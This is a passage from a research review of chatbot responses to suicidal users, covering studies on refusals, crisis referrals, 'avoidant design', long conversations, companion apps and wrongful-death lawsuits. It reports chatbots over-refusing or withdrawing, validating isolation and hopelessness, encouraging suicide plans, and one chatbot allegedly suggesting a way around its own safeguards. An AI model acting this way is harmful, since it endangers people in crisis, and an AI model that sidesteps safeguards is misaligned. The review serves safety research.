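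Ni and Yang present this as a hypothesis and illustrate it with a user's social media post. Researchers have observed that chatbots sometimes withdraw and that some people feel dismissed when this happens. There are only isolated accounts of people concluding that nobody can help them. Researchers have not measured whether people then disclose less or whether their suicidal thoughts get worse.

### Fewer invitations to keep talking

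Some of the clearest evidence of withdrawal comes from UL Research Institutes, an American safety research organisation, and Sentio University in California. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an openly available model about as capable as GPT-4o mini. For each client, they made seven statements in their own words, each revealing one more risk factor, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. They marked whether each reply acknowledged the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, named a specific resource and invited the client to keep talking about the problem.

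Only 14% of the 829 replies contained such an invitation, and invitations became rarer as clients disclosed more. When a client mentioned past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% if the mention came in the first message and 0.8% if it came in the seventh.

The model kept answering, so "withdrawal" is a strong word for this. It nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support from someone. The odds that it acknowledged the risk rose by about 62% every two messages, even as it gave the client less chance to talk about that risk.

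Because every message added a risk factor, the study can't separate the effect of greater risk from that of a longer conversation. Seven messages about a stressful house move might have produced the same decline. Judd and colleagues also tested only one model, and only one therapist rated each reply.

A review found that asking people about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. A meta-analysis covering nearly 50 years of trials found that interventions addressing suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it. This research concerns help from people, so it removes one reason for a chatbot to avoid the subject but does not show that talking to a chatbot helps.

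### How people experience a refusal

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how refusals feel to the people who receive them. They surveyed 32 people who use language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had received a refusal while seeking support.

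One user described feeling shame, and another felt they were losing a friend. A third knew that the refusal was "just the machine with safety protocols" but felt betrayed, and afterwards still felt "like nobody could help me". That remark is the closest in the interviews to Daniel's conclusion that nobody will listen, but it followed a refusal to help with an online argument. Users also described refusals concerning a prayer and how alcohol affects people as they age. A refusal in response to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts could well hurt more, but these interviews can't establish that.

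Softer wording didn't always help. One user came to prefer blunt refusals because soft ones, buried in friendly paragraphs, made it hard to tell what was going on. The same user reacted better to a Replika message that attributed the problem to the chatbot's own limits, saying it was still learning how to talk about the topic.

The survey ratings were less negative than the interviews. Participants read examples of refusals and rated their psychological impact on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Tang and colleagues had drawn the examples mainly from news reports and Reddit discussions, where people are more likely to describe bad experiences than good ones, so one might have expected lower scores. Participants rated the long-term impact (4.07) more favourably than the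 short-term impact (3.49), which suggests some thought a refusal could be upsetting at first and useful later.

Little is known about what people do after a chatbot turns them away. One user moved from ChatGPT to Gemini after a refusal and kept confiding there. A therapist said clients often get upset when she has to act on their suicidal intent, and her impression was that they then don't want to tell her anything more. She thought a therapist could hope to repair that trust in a way an AI potentially couldn't. To find out whether chatbot refusals have the same effect, researchers would have to follow people afterwards and record what they tell chatbots, friends and clinicians.

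### What people did after a referral

For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. They also interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates. About a third of the 53 feared that other people would judge them, about a third had no professional or peer available at the time, and 26% didn't want to burden anyone.

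After the conversation, 60% took a step the researchers considered positive. They used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested (22%), sought professional care (20%), or talked to a friend, relative or other peer (18%). Another 16% went to sleep, which the researchers count as a sign that the immediate danger had eased. Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one. One respondent, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", went to bed.

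This result comes from a small sample, and only four of the 53 respondents were actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot. Others were coping with a bereavement, a partner's infidelity or a family argument, and may not have thought that a crisis line was meant for them. More than half of the respondents had never tried a helpline in any crisis. Each respondent described a single memorable conversation, and 79% were satisfied with it, so the sample may leave out people who gave up on chatbots after a bad reply.

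Ajmani and colleagues don't report how many of the 53 received a referral. If 20 did, and one in 20 people who receive a referral call, there would still be a 36% chance that nobody in the sample called. Yet if a chatbot gave a referral to each of the roughly 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT, the same rate would produce about 60,000 calls a week. The absence of calls in this survey is therefore a poor reason to stop giving out the number, and a better reason to look for ways to make people more likely to call. Ajmani and colleagues also cite earlier research in which helpline notices in search results did little to increase helpline use, which strengthens the case for looking.

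### The case for referring people

A referral is only useful if the service it leads to can help. Ajmani and colleagues cite an evaluation of calls to the American Lifeline, now 988, as evidence that crisis lines reduce callers' immediate risk. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the American service Crisis Text Line, report that text-based services reduce distress in the short term and that young people find them helpful. However, they consider the evidence insufficient to show that these services reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Evidence of such reductions is also insufficient for most psychological treatments for suicidal young people.

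Crisis counsellors can also send help to someone in immediate danger, which deters some people from calling. One user interviewed by Tang and colleagues avoided 988 after the service had checked their location, and worried that a call could bring the police to someone's door. Tang and colleagues confirm that American crisis lines may trace a caller or involve the police, for example when they detect an imminent risk. The tone of the advice put other users off. One felt "infantilized" by a recommendation to see a doctor, since anyone with a phone already knows that doctors exist.

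The professionals in the same study still generally favoured referral. One admitted that getting only a phone number could feel as if the AI were "hanging up on them". Another reasoned that a person in crisis might misread any reply, so the safest default is to hand over to a human. ChatGPT's advice to seek help made one user angry and sad, but they later thought it was right and wished they had listened sooner. They lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, which made the advice much easier to follow.

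Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists several further reasons for companies to be cautious, drawing partly on a workshop with company representatives in March 2026. Risk assessments are poor at predicting suicide, and some users would rather talk to an AI than to the person it refers them to. Laws in different places may also contradict one another or lack supporting evidence. California's SB 243, for instance, requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal ideation to crisis services. Tang and colleagues worry that such rules encourage standard replies that are easy to defend legally but barely address the person's situation.

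Giving a number also leaves the hardest step to the person in crisis. Zuromski and colleagues therefore call it a bare minimum. They found no research on whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend. Outside chatbots, programmes that ask people what stops them from seeking help and then address that obstacle have shown promise. If Daniel said he wouldn't call because he was afraid of being sent to hospital, a chatbot could explain what usually happens on a call instead of repeating the number. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot can do this well.

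### The argument against avoidant design

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues argued in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (March 2026) that some companies design chatbots to engage as little as possible with people in crisis, mainly to limit their own legal liability. The researchers call this "avoidant design". They accept that it protects users from unreliable advice, but point out that it withholds support from people who may have no alternative. A teenager who gets a standard helpline message the first time they open up may not try again. The researchers argue that because so many people use chatbots, avoidant design could damage mental health across a whole population.

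Their alternative comes from programmes that train teachers, religious leaders and other non-clinicians to notice warning signs, calm people down and connect them with help. A chatbot in this role would ask directly about suicide and respond in proportion to the answer. It would stay in the conversation before and during a referral, and help the person find a next step they might actually take, such as choosing a local support group or practising a call to a crisis line. Ajmani and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one, similarly suggest helping the user choose one person to contact and decide what to say.

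The comparison with teachers is limited because a teacher often knows the pupil, can stay in the room and can fetch help. A longer conversation also gives a chatbot more chances to make the errors described in earlier sections, such as missing a sign of risk or agreeing with a harmful belief. Kaveladze and colleagues acknowledge that users may come to rely on the chatbot too much and that younger children need stricter safeguards. They also say that a companion app that has spent months playing a character, such as a zany alien, can't stay in character during a crisis but would jar the user by dropping the character.

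Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot, supported the work and employed several of the researchers. The paper proposes that governments protect developers from liability if they follow agreed guidelines for crisis support, which would benefit companies even if it didn't help users. Two other researchers work for a company that trains people in suicide prevention. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but the paper contains no new data, so its central claim that chatbots would do more good than harm by engaging more needs testing.

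### Refusing less and replying better

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues ran the most informative test so far, described in *Risk and Refusal* (2026). They gave eight models posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm: 1,504 from the Reddit forum r/SuicideWatch, 1,500 from a dataset for detecting self-harm on social media, and 243 from X. Each model answered each post four times: with the post alone, with labels describing the post, with a protocol for responding that the researchers had developed with clinicians, and with both the labels and the protocol.

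Software labeled the Reddit posts by looking for components of the interpersonal theory, such as loneliness and feeling like a burden. Human annotators labeled the other two sets for self-harm.

The model judge, GPT-5 nano, classified each reply as a refusal or not. Refusals included replies that merely referred the person to someone else or offered generic sympathy. The judge separately checked each reply for 29 possible faults, including missed signs of risk, inaccurate information, agreement with harmful beliefs and overconfidence. The table shows the results for the Reddit posts, with replies flagged if they had at least one fault.

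| Model | Refusals, post alone | Flagged, post alone | Flagged, with labels | Flagged, with protocol | Flagged, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.4% | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 26.5% | 26.7% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.3% | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.4% | 48.8% | 49.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
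| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9% | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.7% | 63.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% | 3.3% |

When given only the post, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini were the only models that refused at all often. The other five refused to answer less than 3% of posts in every set. On the Reddit posts, all eight models produced many more flagged replies than refusals, and for most of them the most common fault was failing to respond properly to signs of distress or risk. Refusal was therefore a smaller problem for these models than the argument about avoidant design implies, at least when a person sends a single message.

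Adding labels made some models refuse less. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on Reddit fell from 12.9% to 1.2%. But the share of flagged replies rose significantly in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none. Most of the increase came from replies that missed or mishandled signs of risk, even though the labels pointed those signs out. The prompt also told the models not to mention the labels explicitly, which may have discouraged them from naming the risk at all.

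Labels had mixed effects on the other two sets. MedGemma's flagged replies fell from 45.8% to 26.1% on the self-harm dataset, while Gemma's rose from 24.3% to 67.4% on the posts from X. Gemma's replies to those posts more often contained inaccurate information, which included unreliable or irrelevant resources and inappropriate advice to escalate. A nonexistent hotline number is a serious fault even if the reply otherwise seems engaged and caring.

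The protocol worked much better. Combined with labels, it reduced the share of flagged replies to Reddit posts from between 17.8% and 63.9%, depending on the model, to between 1.9% and 3.3%. The reduction was significant for every model on all three sets. The protocol alone reduced refusals in the models that refused most, and it significantly reduced flagged replies in 22 of the 24 comparisons. One of the two exceptions was Gemini on the posts from X, where 16.5% of replies were still flagged. Without labels, each model had to judge the level of concern itself, and Gemini may have set it too low for some of these posts. Its rate fell to 2.1% when labels set the level.

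Goel and colleagues also altered Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B internally to suppress refusals, without teaching them to give better answers. They tested the altered models on sets that included every post the models had originally refused. Outright refusals almost disappeared, but flagged replies became more common in five of six comparisons and stayed level in the sixth. On the Reddit set, the share of replies flagged rose from 44.7% to 71.4% for Phi-4-mini and from 48.2% to 71.9% for Llama. Both models also became less likely to name the risk of suicide or self-harm.

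The reverse test gave a similar result. When the researchers restored some of Phi-4-mini's refusals while it followed the protocol, refusals on Reddit rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies had a fault. By this measure, the protocol's benefit came mostly from better replies rather than fewer refusals.

Under the protocol, the model's reply to a person in crisis should be under about 150 words, with no coping exercises or general advice. The model should say that it is concerned, acknowledge the person's distress, give emergency and crisis line details, and encourage them to contact someone they trust who can be with them. It should end by asking whether they are safe and can reach one of these supports. This is still a crisis referral, but it is warm, and the closing question would give Daniel a reason to write back. For people at lower risk, the protocol allows more conversation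 and practical help.

The rates of flagged replies were low partly because the protocol closely matches the scoring. The judge looked for faults such as missing signs of suicide risk or failing to defer to professionals, and the protocol tells models to address the risk and direct people to human help. Short replies also leave less room for mistakes. The scores don't measure outcomes for users, and Goel and colleagues caution against assuming that people with suicidal thoughts would fare better because the scores improved. The respondent who went to bed frustrated had already been told many times to call a helpline, and might have found the protocol's referral kinder but been no more willing to call.

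## Long conversations and companion apps

Daniel may write to a chatbot every night for months, but most of the tests described so far used a single message or a short exchange. They would miss harm that builds up gradually. Few of them included companion apps, which people use for long conversations like his.

### How earlier messages shape later replies

A language model writes each reply by continuing the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Suppose Daniel says he skipped dinner with his sister, and the chatbot replies that he was right to protect his energy. A week later, he says he skipped a friend's birthday. The conversation already contains a reply approving of a similar decision, so approving again is the most consistent way to continue it. A sycophantic model would tend to approve even without this history.

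In December 2025, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, described a test of this problem using real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles. Older Claude models had sometimes handled these conversations badly, and newer models took over partway through. The model taking over treats the earlier replies as its own, which Anthropic compares to steering a ship that is already moving. The older Claude Opus 4.1 gave an appropriate response in only 36% of cases, while the figure was 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 91% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic doesn't report how the models answered the same messages without the earlier replies, so it's unclear how much those replies lowered the scores.

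### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates those safeguards.

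OpenAI has since reported progress. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that its latest models at the time were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph from OpenAI's 40-turn test showing that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation got longer, while the October version stayed more stable.

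In May 2026, OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* that further changes had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company did not give the starting rate, so safe responses could have risen from 20% to 30%, leaving 70% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of a conversation's history. Their test, DelusionEval, uses real transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. When a user expressed suicidal ideation, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and adding another 350 earlier messages raised this to 41.1%. The added messages came from conversations that had already gone wrong, so the increase may be due to their content rather than their length. Researchers could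 check this by adding 350 messages about an unrelated topic, such as cooking.

A long conversation history does not have to make a model unsafe. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) concludes that models can be prevented from reinforcing delusions, since the safer ones resisted doing so, though it examined replies to delusional beliefs rather than suicidal thoughts. Slashdot's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User To Test Chatbot Safety* (2026) reports that the newest GPT model and Claude were the safest in that study, and Grok and Gemini were the least safe.

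Longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to respond unsafely, which can make its safeguards seem to weaken. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play companions while a simulated user pressed them towards 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, including encouraging self-harm. On average, the models behaved unsafely in 9.8% of conversations with one reply and 28.1% of those with seven. In 84% of the unsafe seven-reply conversations, the first reply was safe.

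A longer conversation gives a chatbot more chances to fail, even if its safeguards stay equally strong. GPT-4o mini failed in 17% of the one-reply conversations. If each reply in a seven-reply conversation had an independent 17% chance of failing, about 73% of those conversations would contain a failure, but only 50% did. The experiment is good evidence that single-message tests miss most failures, but not that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. Newer models did much better: GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 5.4% of seven-reply conversations and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.1%.

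### Memory, role-play and continued use

Some chatbots save details from one conversation and use them in later ones. If Daniel has told a chatbot that he is lonely and later asks it for weekend ideas, it might suggest a club where he could meet people, but it might also bring up worries he had put aside for the day. Morrin and colleagues want tests to record whether a chatbot that recalls something about a user then validates and escalates it.

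Memory can also protect people. If Daniel drops hints of risk in separate conversations, a chatbot can connect them only if it remembers the earlier conversations. The May 2026 changes to ChatGPT include "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests of risk spread across several conversations, the changes improved safe responses about suicide and self-harm by 39%, but OpenAI again did not state the starting rate.

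During role-play, a model may treat a user's real distress as part of the story. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* reports that models in Transluce's simulations often complied when users asked for role-play involving their own death.

Companies may also have commercial reasons to keep people talking. Zuromski and colleagues report that companion apps tend to do worse than general-purpose chatbots in simulated adolescent crises. The researchers think this is probably because the apps prioritise engagement and emotional connection, which can conflict with setting limits. Makers of general-purpose chatbots may face similar pressures. According to The Decoder, a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its goal isn't to hold people's attention.

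A strategy paper shows what a company was considering but not how it trained its model. A direct test would compare two versions of the same companion app, one tuned for longer use and one for users' well-being, and measure how often each one encourages Daniel to call his sister.

### Replies that support withdrawal

Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, posed as three troubled teenagers in conversations of 15 to 30 minutes with ten chatbots, including companion apps, therapy apps and ChatGPT. Each teenager asked each chatbot to support two dangerous or unwise proposals. Clark reports that the chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals (32%), although the paper's tables add up to 20. Clark also reports a rate of 58% for the two companion apps, but in the paper's table Nomi endorsed five of the six proposals and Replika three, or 67% combined.

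Nine of the ten chatbots supported a depressed 15-year-old girl's plan to stay in her room for a month without talking to any human. Some offered to draft letters to persuade her parents. The girl had said that isolating herself eased her urges to self-harm, so the chatbots may have wrongly treated her withdrawal as a way of coping. Three of the chatbots also supported her veiled wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", though all ten responded immediately to explicit mentions of suicide.

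Several chatbots raised concerns about a plan and then endorsed it when Clark pressed them. A test of only their first replies would have missed the endorsements. But Clark pressed every chatbot to take a clear position and praised them for being supportive, which makes endorsement more likely. The study was also small, and Clark, its only author, chose the chatbots and decided which proposals were harmful.

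A larger study also found that companions handled withdrawal worse than open talk of suicide. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) ran conversations between simulated users and Replika, which was set up as a boyfriend or girlfriend. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 90.9% supported or mirrored what the user had said and 15.2% were harmful.

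In conversations with depressed users about withdrawing from people, 46.9% of Replika's replies were harmful. In one, it wrote, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." The rate was 6.2% for passive suicidal ideation and zero for active ideation. Such a companion might spend weeks telling Daniel that he needed nobody else, and then respond well if he said he wanted to die.

When Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI, a model labelled 35.7% of replies harmful. The model's safety labels for Replika matched human labels in 86.8% of 250 exchanges. If those exchanges were typical, that is only slightly better than labelling every reply harmless, which would have been right about 85% of the time.

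### The MIRROR-Eval comparison

Companion apps have drawn particular concern since a 14-year-old Character.AI user died by suicide, but few studies have compared them with general-purpose chatbots under the same conditions. In October 2026, researchers from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI published such a comparison, called MIRROR-Eval, in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026). They tested the public versions of six products, including Character.AI with three different characters, for a total of eight configurations.

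An openly available language model played six users: a 13-year-old girl, a 17-year-old boy, a 19-year-old man, a 26-year-old woman, a 42-year-old man and a 68-year-old widow. Each had a detailed background set in Singapore. In half the conversations the user had passive suicidal ideation, and in the other half an explicit plan. The researchers kept ten conversations of 20 turns for each combination of product, user and stage of suicidal thinking, 960 in total.

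GPT-5.4 then judged every reply and flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as shaming the user, agreeing that their situation is hopeless or claiming to replace professional care. One reply could receive several flags, so the number of flags can exceed the number of flagged replies.

| Product | Conversations with five or more flags | Average flags per conversation (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
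| Character.AI, Therapist | 92.5% | 15 |
| Character.AI, Bully Cheerleader | 86.7% | 17 |
| Character.AI, Best Friend | 85.0% | 16 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.4 |

Even GPT-5.5 and Claude received at least one flag in almost half of their conversations. Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, did about as badly as the companion apps, so being sold as a companion can't fully explain the failures. The researchers say they can't determine from their data whether the failures come from training, instructions to the model or product design.

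A character's personality affected the kind of harm more than the amount. The Bully Cheerleader shamed users with passive suicidal ideation an average of 4.6 times per conversation, while the Best Friend almost never did. But the Best Friend agreed with harmful beliefs more often, and it had nearly as many conversations with five or more flags.

Companion apps were not clearly worse on the behaviour most closely related to thwarted belongingness, which was presenting the chatbot as better than human company or as the only company the user needed. At the ideation stage, general-purpose chatbots were flagged for this an average of 2.4 times per conversation and companion apps 2.1 times. Grok was flagged for it most often, and this behaviour accounted for most of GPT-5.5's flags at that stage. General-purpose chatbots also encouraged human contact far more often, about 3.6 times per conversation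 compared with 0.7 for companion apps.

### What changed when users had a plan

When the simulated users had a plan, the average number of flags per conversation rose from 6.0 to 18.0 for Replika and from 10.6 to 21.2 for the Best Friend. The companion apps shamed users less but more often claimed to replace professional care. Flags for that claim rose from about 2 to almost 6 per conversation. In 170 of their 240 planning conversations (71%), the apps also romanticised suicide, encouraged the plan or gave dangerous information. In the interpersonal theory, some of these replies could affect a person's capability for suicide as well as their desire for it.

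Among the general-purpose chatbots, the share of conversations with five or more flags fell from 23.3% to 10.0% for GPT-5.5 and from about 43% to 28% for Gemini, but rose from 65% to 100% for Grok. GPT-5.5 and Gemini may respond more reliably to an explicit plan than to a vague wish to be dead, which would be consistent with chatbots' difficulty with indirect wording in other tests.

The judge also assessed whether each chatbot had recognised the user's risk. Grok did so in 85% of its conversations, but it also received five or more flags in 82.5%. When the widow said she sometimes wished God would take her, Grok recognised the risk and acknowledged how tired she was. But it then made the wish seem normal by calling it understandable, declined to suggest a doctor, and invited her to come back for company at any hour.

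The Therapist character failed in the opposite tone. When the 42-year-old man said he was tired of being a burden, it scoffed and pointed out that his wife was working double shifts while he drank. The judge counted the risk as recognised in this conversation too. Earlier tests of single replies found little sign of chatbots agreeing that someone is a burden. This reply comes close to agreeing, although it is one example from a simulated conversation.

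Companion apps also referred users to crisis services much less often. At the planning stage, 17.9% of their conversations included a referral or an urgent safety check, compared with 96.7% for general-purpose chatbots.

The Character.AI characters fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of ideation conversations, depending on the character, but in only 17% to 28% of planning conversations. The scoring rules may exaggerate this fall, because a conversation could count as partly recognised at best if the chatbot missed a single statement about a plan, and this rule would rarely apply to ideation conversations. Claude's recognition also fell, from 100% to 76.7%, although it had the fewest flags.

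### How reliable the comparison is

Each simulated user had a script for how the crisis should escalate. A real person might calm down after a good reply or close the app after a cruel one, so the rates don't show how often real users receive harmful replies. There were only six simulated users, all played by the same model. Repeating each scenario ten times makes its result more precise but doesn't show how the chatbots would respond to other people.

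A larger concern is that OpenAI makes both the judge, GPT-5.4, and one of the models it graded, GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Claude still scored higher than GPT-5.5, but any bias towards GPT-5.5 could have widened its lead over Gemini. The bias would have to be very large to explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and the companion apps.

Six experts reviewed the rubric's definitions and agreed with most of them, but Liao, Lim and colleagues do not report checking the judge's labels against human labels. Such checks matter because judges vary in accuracy. The judge in *CompanionSafe* agreed almost perfectly with people (a kappa of 0.95), while the judges that Bentley and colleagues tried missed some of the most harmful cases.

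The most common flag for companion apps at the planning stage was replacing professional care, but only four of the six experts accepted its definition. The researchers revised the rubric after the experts' feedback. Without this flag, each companion configuration would still average at least 12 flags per planning conversation, compared with fewer than two for GPT-5.5 and Claude.

The results for Replika are hard to reconcile with those of Juneja and Lomidze, who found no harmful replies to active suicidal ideation. Juneja and Lomidze's users may have stated their intent more directly, and Replika may have changed between the tests. The judges also applied different standards. The wide gap between Claude and the companion apps is more reliable than any single rate for Replika.

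MIRROR-Eval also doesn't show whether long conversations make chatbots less safe, because every conversation had 20 turns and the published results don't report when the flags occurred. The judge labelled each turn, though, and the team has released the dataset for verified research, so others could find out.

### Judging whole conversations

Suppose two chatbots each give Daniel a hotline number in their tenth reply. One spent the first nine replies agreeing that his friends had abandoned him, while the other helped him write to one of those friends. A test that grades only the final reply would give both chatbots the same score.

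Morrin and colleagues therefore argue that safety tests should track when a warning sign first appears in a conversation, how it develops, and whether the chatbot keeps responding to it. They point out that medical schools assess trainee doctors over whole interviews with actors, not on a single line. Many multi-turn tests last about five turns, whereas harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Morrin and colleagues suggest using occasional long tests to check whether short ones predict what happens later.

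Longer tests cost more and are harder to standardise because each reply changes what the user says next. A fixed script avoids that problem, but its messages don't adapt to the chatbot's replies. Developers may also train their models on a published script, which makes it less useful as a test. Testers still need to check single replies for acute dangers, since one reply with dangerous information can do harm even if the rest of the conversation is good.

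A person can also get worse without the chatbot writing anything that a judge would flag. Daniel's conversations might all be kind and sensible, but if they last until four every morning, he could become exhausted and stop seeing people. Two users can write similar messages in very different states of mind. Morrin and colleagues want researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they feel and how strongly they want to continue, and then to track their sleep and behaviour. They also propose that researchers, with patients' consent, could link donated transcripts to health records of events such as hospital admissions and self-harm.

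## Deaths, transcripts and lawsuits

Lawsuits over suicides quote chatbot conversations with real people, some from the last minutes of their lives, while tests with simulated users can't connect a chatbot's replies to a death. But most of the quotations come from complaints, which set out the accusations of families and their lawyers. The companies dispute what the conversations show.

### Sewell Setzer and a Character.AI companion

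Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. *The Trial of ChatGPT* (2025), a commentary in Psychiatric Times by the psychiatrist Steven Hyler, quotes their last exchange. Minutes before he died, Setzer wrote that he could "come home right now", and the chatbot replied "please do, my sweet king".

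In October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the startup's technology. According to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025), she alleged that Character.AI programmed its chatbots to pose as a real person, a psychotherapist and an adult lover, until her son no longer wanted to live outside their world. If she is right, the case illustrates extreme withdrawal from other people. It may also illustrate a lowered fear of death, if he saw dying as a way to reach someone he loved.

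The chatbot's last reply didn't suggest that he seek help. But the reply would fit an ordinary romantic scene, and nothing in it indicates that the model had detected a reference to suicide. The chatbots that endorsed a girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity" may also have missed such a reference.

Setzer was in therapy, and his family knew he was struggling. Hyler thinks Setzer's access to lethal means mattered more than his conversations with the chatbot. Character.AI and Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing among other things that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. That argument is separate from the question of whether the conversations contributed to his death.

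### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine was a 16-year-old from California with a chronic illness and depression. According to Hyler, he had attentive parents and told his therapist that he wasn't having suicidal thoughts. Court filings later showed more than 200 mentions of suicide in his conversations with ChatGPT.

His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave him practical details about suicide and failed to escalate the risk. Hyler adds that it suggested a way around its own safeguards. If these accounts are accurate, the replies illustrate how a chatbot can increase someone's capability for suicide. His secrecy fits the idea that people confide in chatbots instead of other people, though he might have hidden his thoughts anyway. Techdirt cites a review which found that about half of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent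 in the week or month before.

OpenAI responded in court that November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claim that ChatGPT directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. It said his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI also blamed his misuse of the product.

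Cantor and colleagues found that direct answers to risky questions often come with a crisis referral, so both sides could be right about what ChatGPT wrote. The hundred referrals support OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT tried to direct him to help, but they also suggest that it detected the risk many times and the conversations still continued.

### Alice Carrier and ChatGPT

Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in 2025 at 24. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI in June 2026. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) describes the allegations. Alice first used ChatGPT in 2023 to fix computers and gaming consoles, and a year later began asking it about her suicidal thoughts. At first it pointed her to a crisis hotline or emergency services. Her mother alleges that as OpenAI made ChatGPT sound more human, Alice confided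 in it more, and it criticised her partner and encouraged her to keep chatting.

When she wrote that she had attempted suicide, ChatGPT again suggested a hotline. She replied that hotlines didn't help, and it agreed. At one point it wrote, "Maybe this is just the end." If the excerpts are representative, the case combines several of the proposed mechanisms. ChatGPT's criticism of her partner could have deepened her isolation, and its agreement about hotlines would be sycophancy. Its remark about "the end" could have confirmed her hopelessness.

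OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that the version of ChatGPT she used is no longer available. It also said it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses with advice from mental health experts.

Kristie Carrier alleges that Alice disclosed suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that OpenAI's systems never flagged a conversation for human review or ended one. Carrier wants the court to make OpenAI end conversations about self-harm automatically. This would stop a chatbot from agreeing that hotlines are useless, but Ni and Yang suspect that this kind of abrupt withdrawal causes harm.

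### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025. His father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google in a California federal court in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* describes the case as apparently the first wrongful death suit over Gemini.

AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* summarises a complaint in which Joel Gavalas alleges that Gemini claimed to be a sentient superintelligence, called itself his son's wife and sent the son on armed "missions". It then allegedly presented death as a passage in which the son's consciousness would leave his body. Gavalas also alleges that his son's account had triggered 38 flags for content related to self-harm and violence, but that Google did not intervene.

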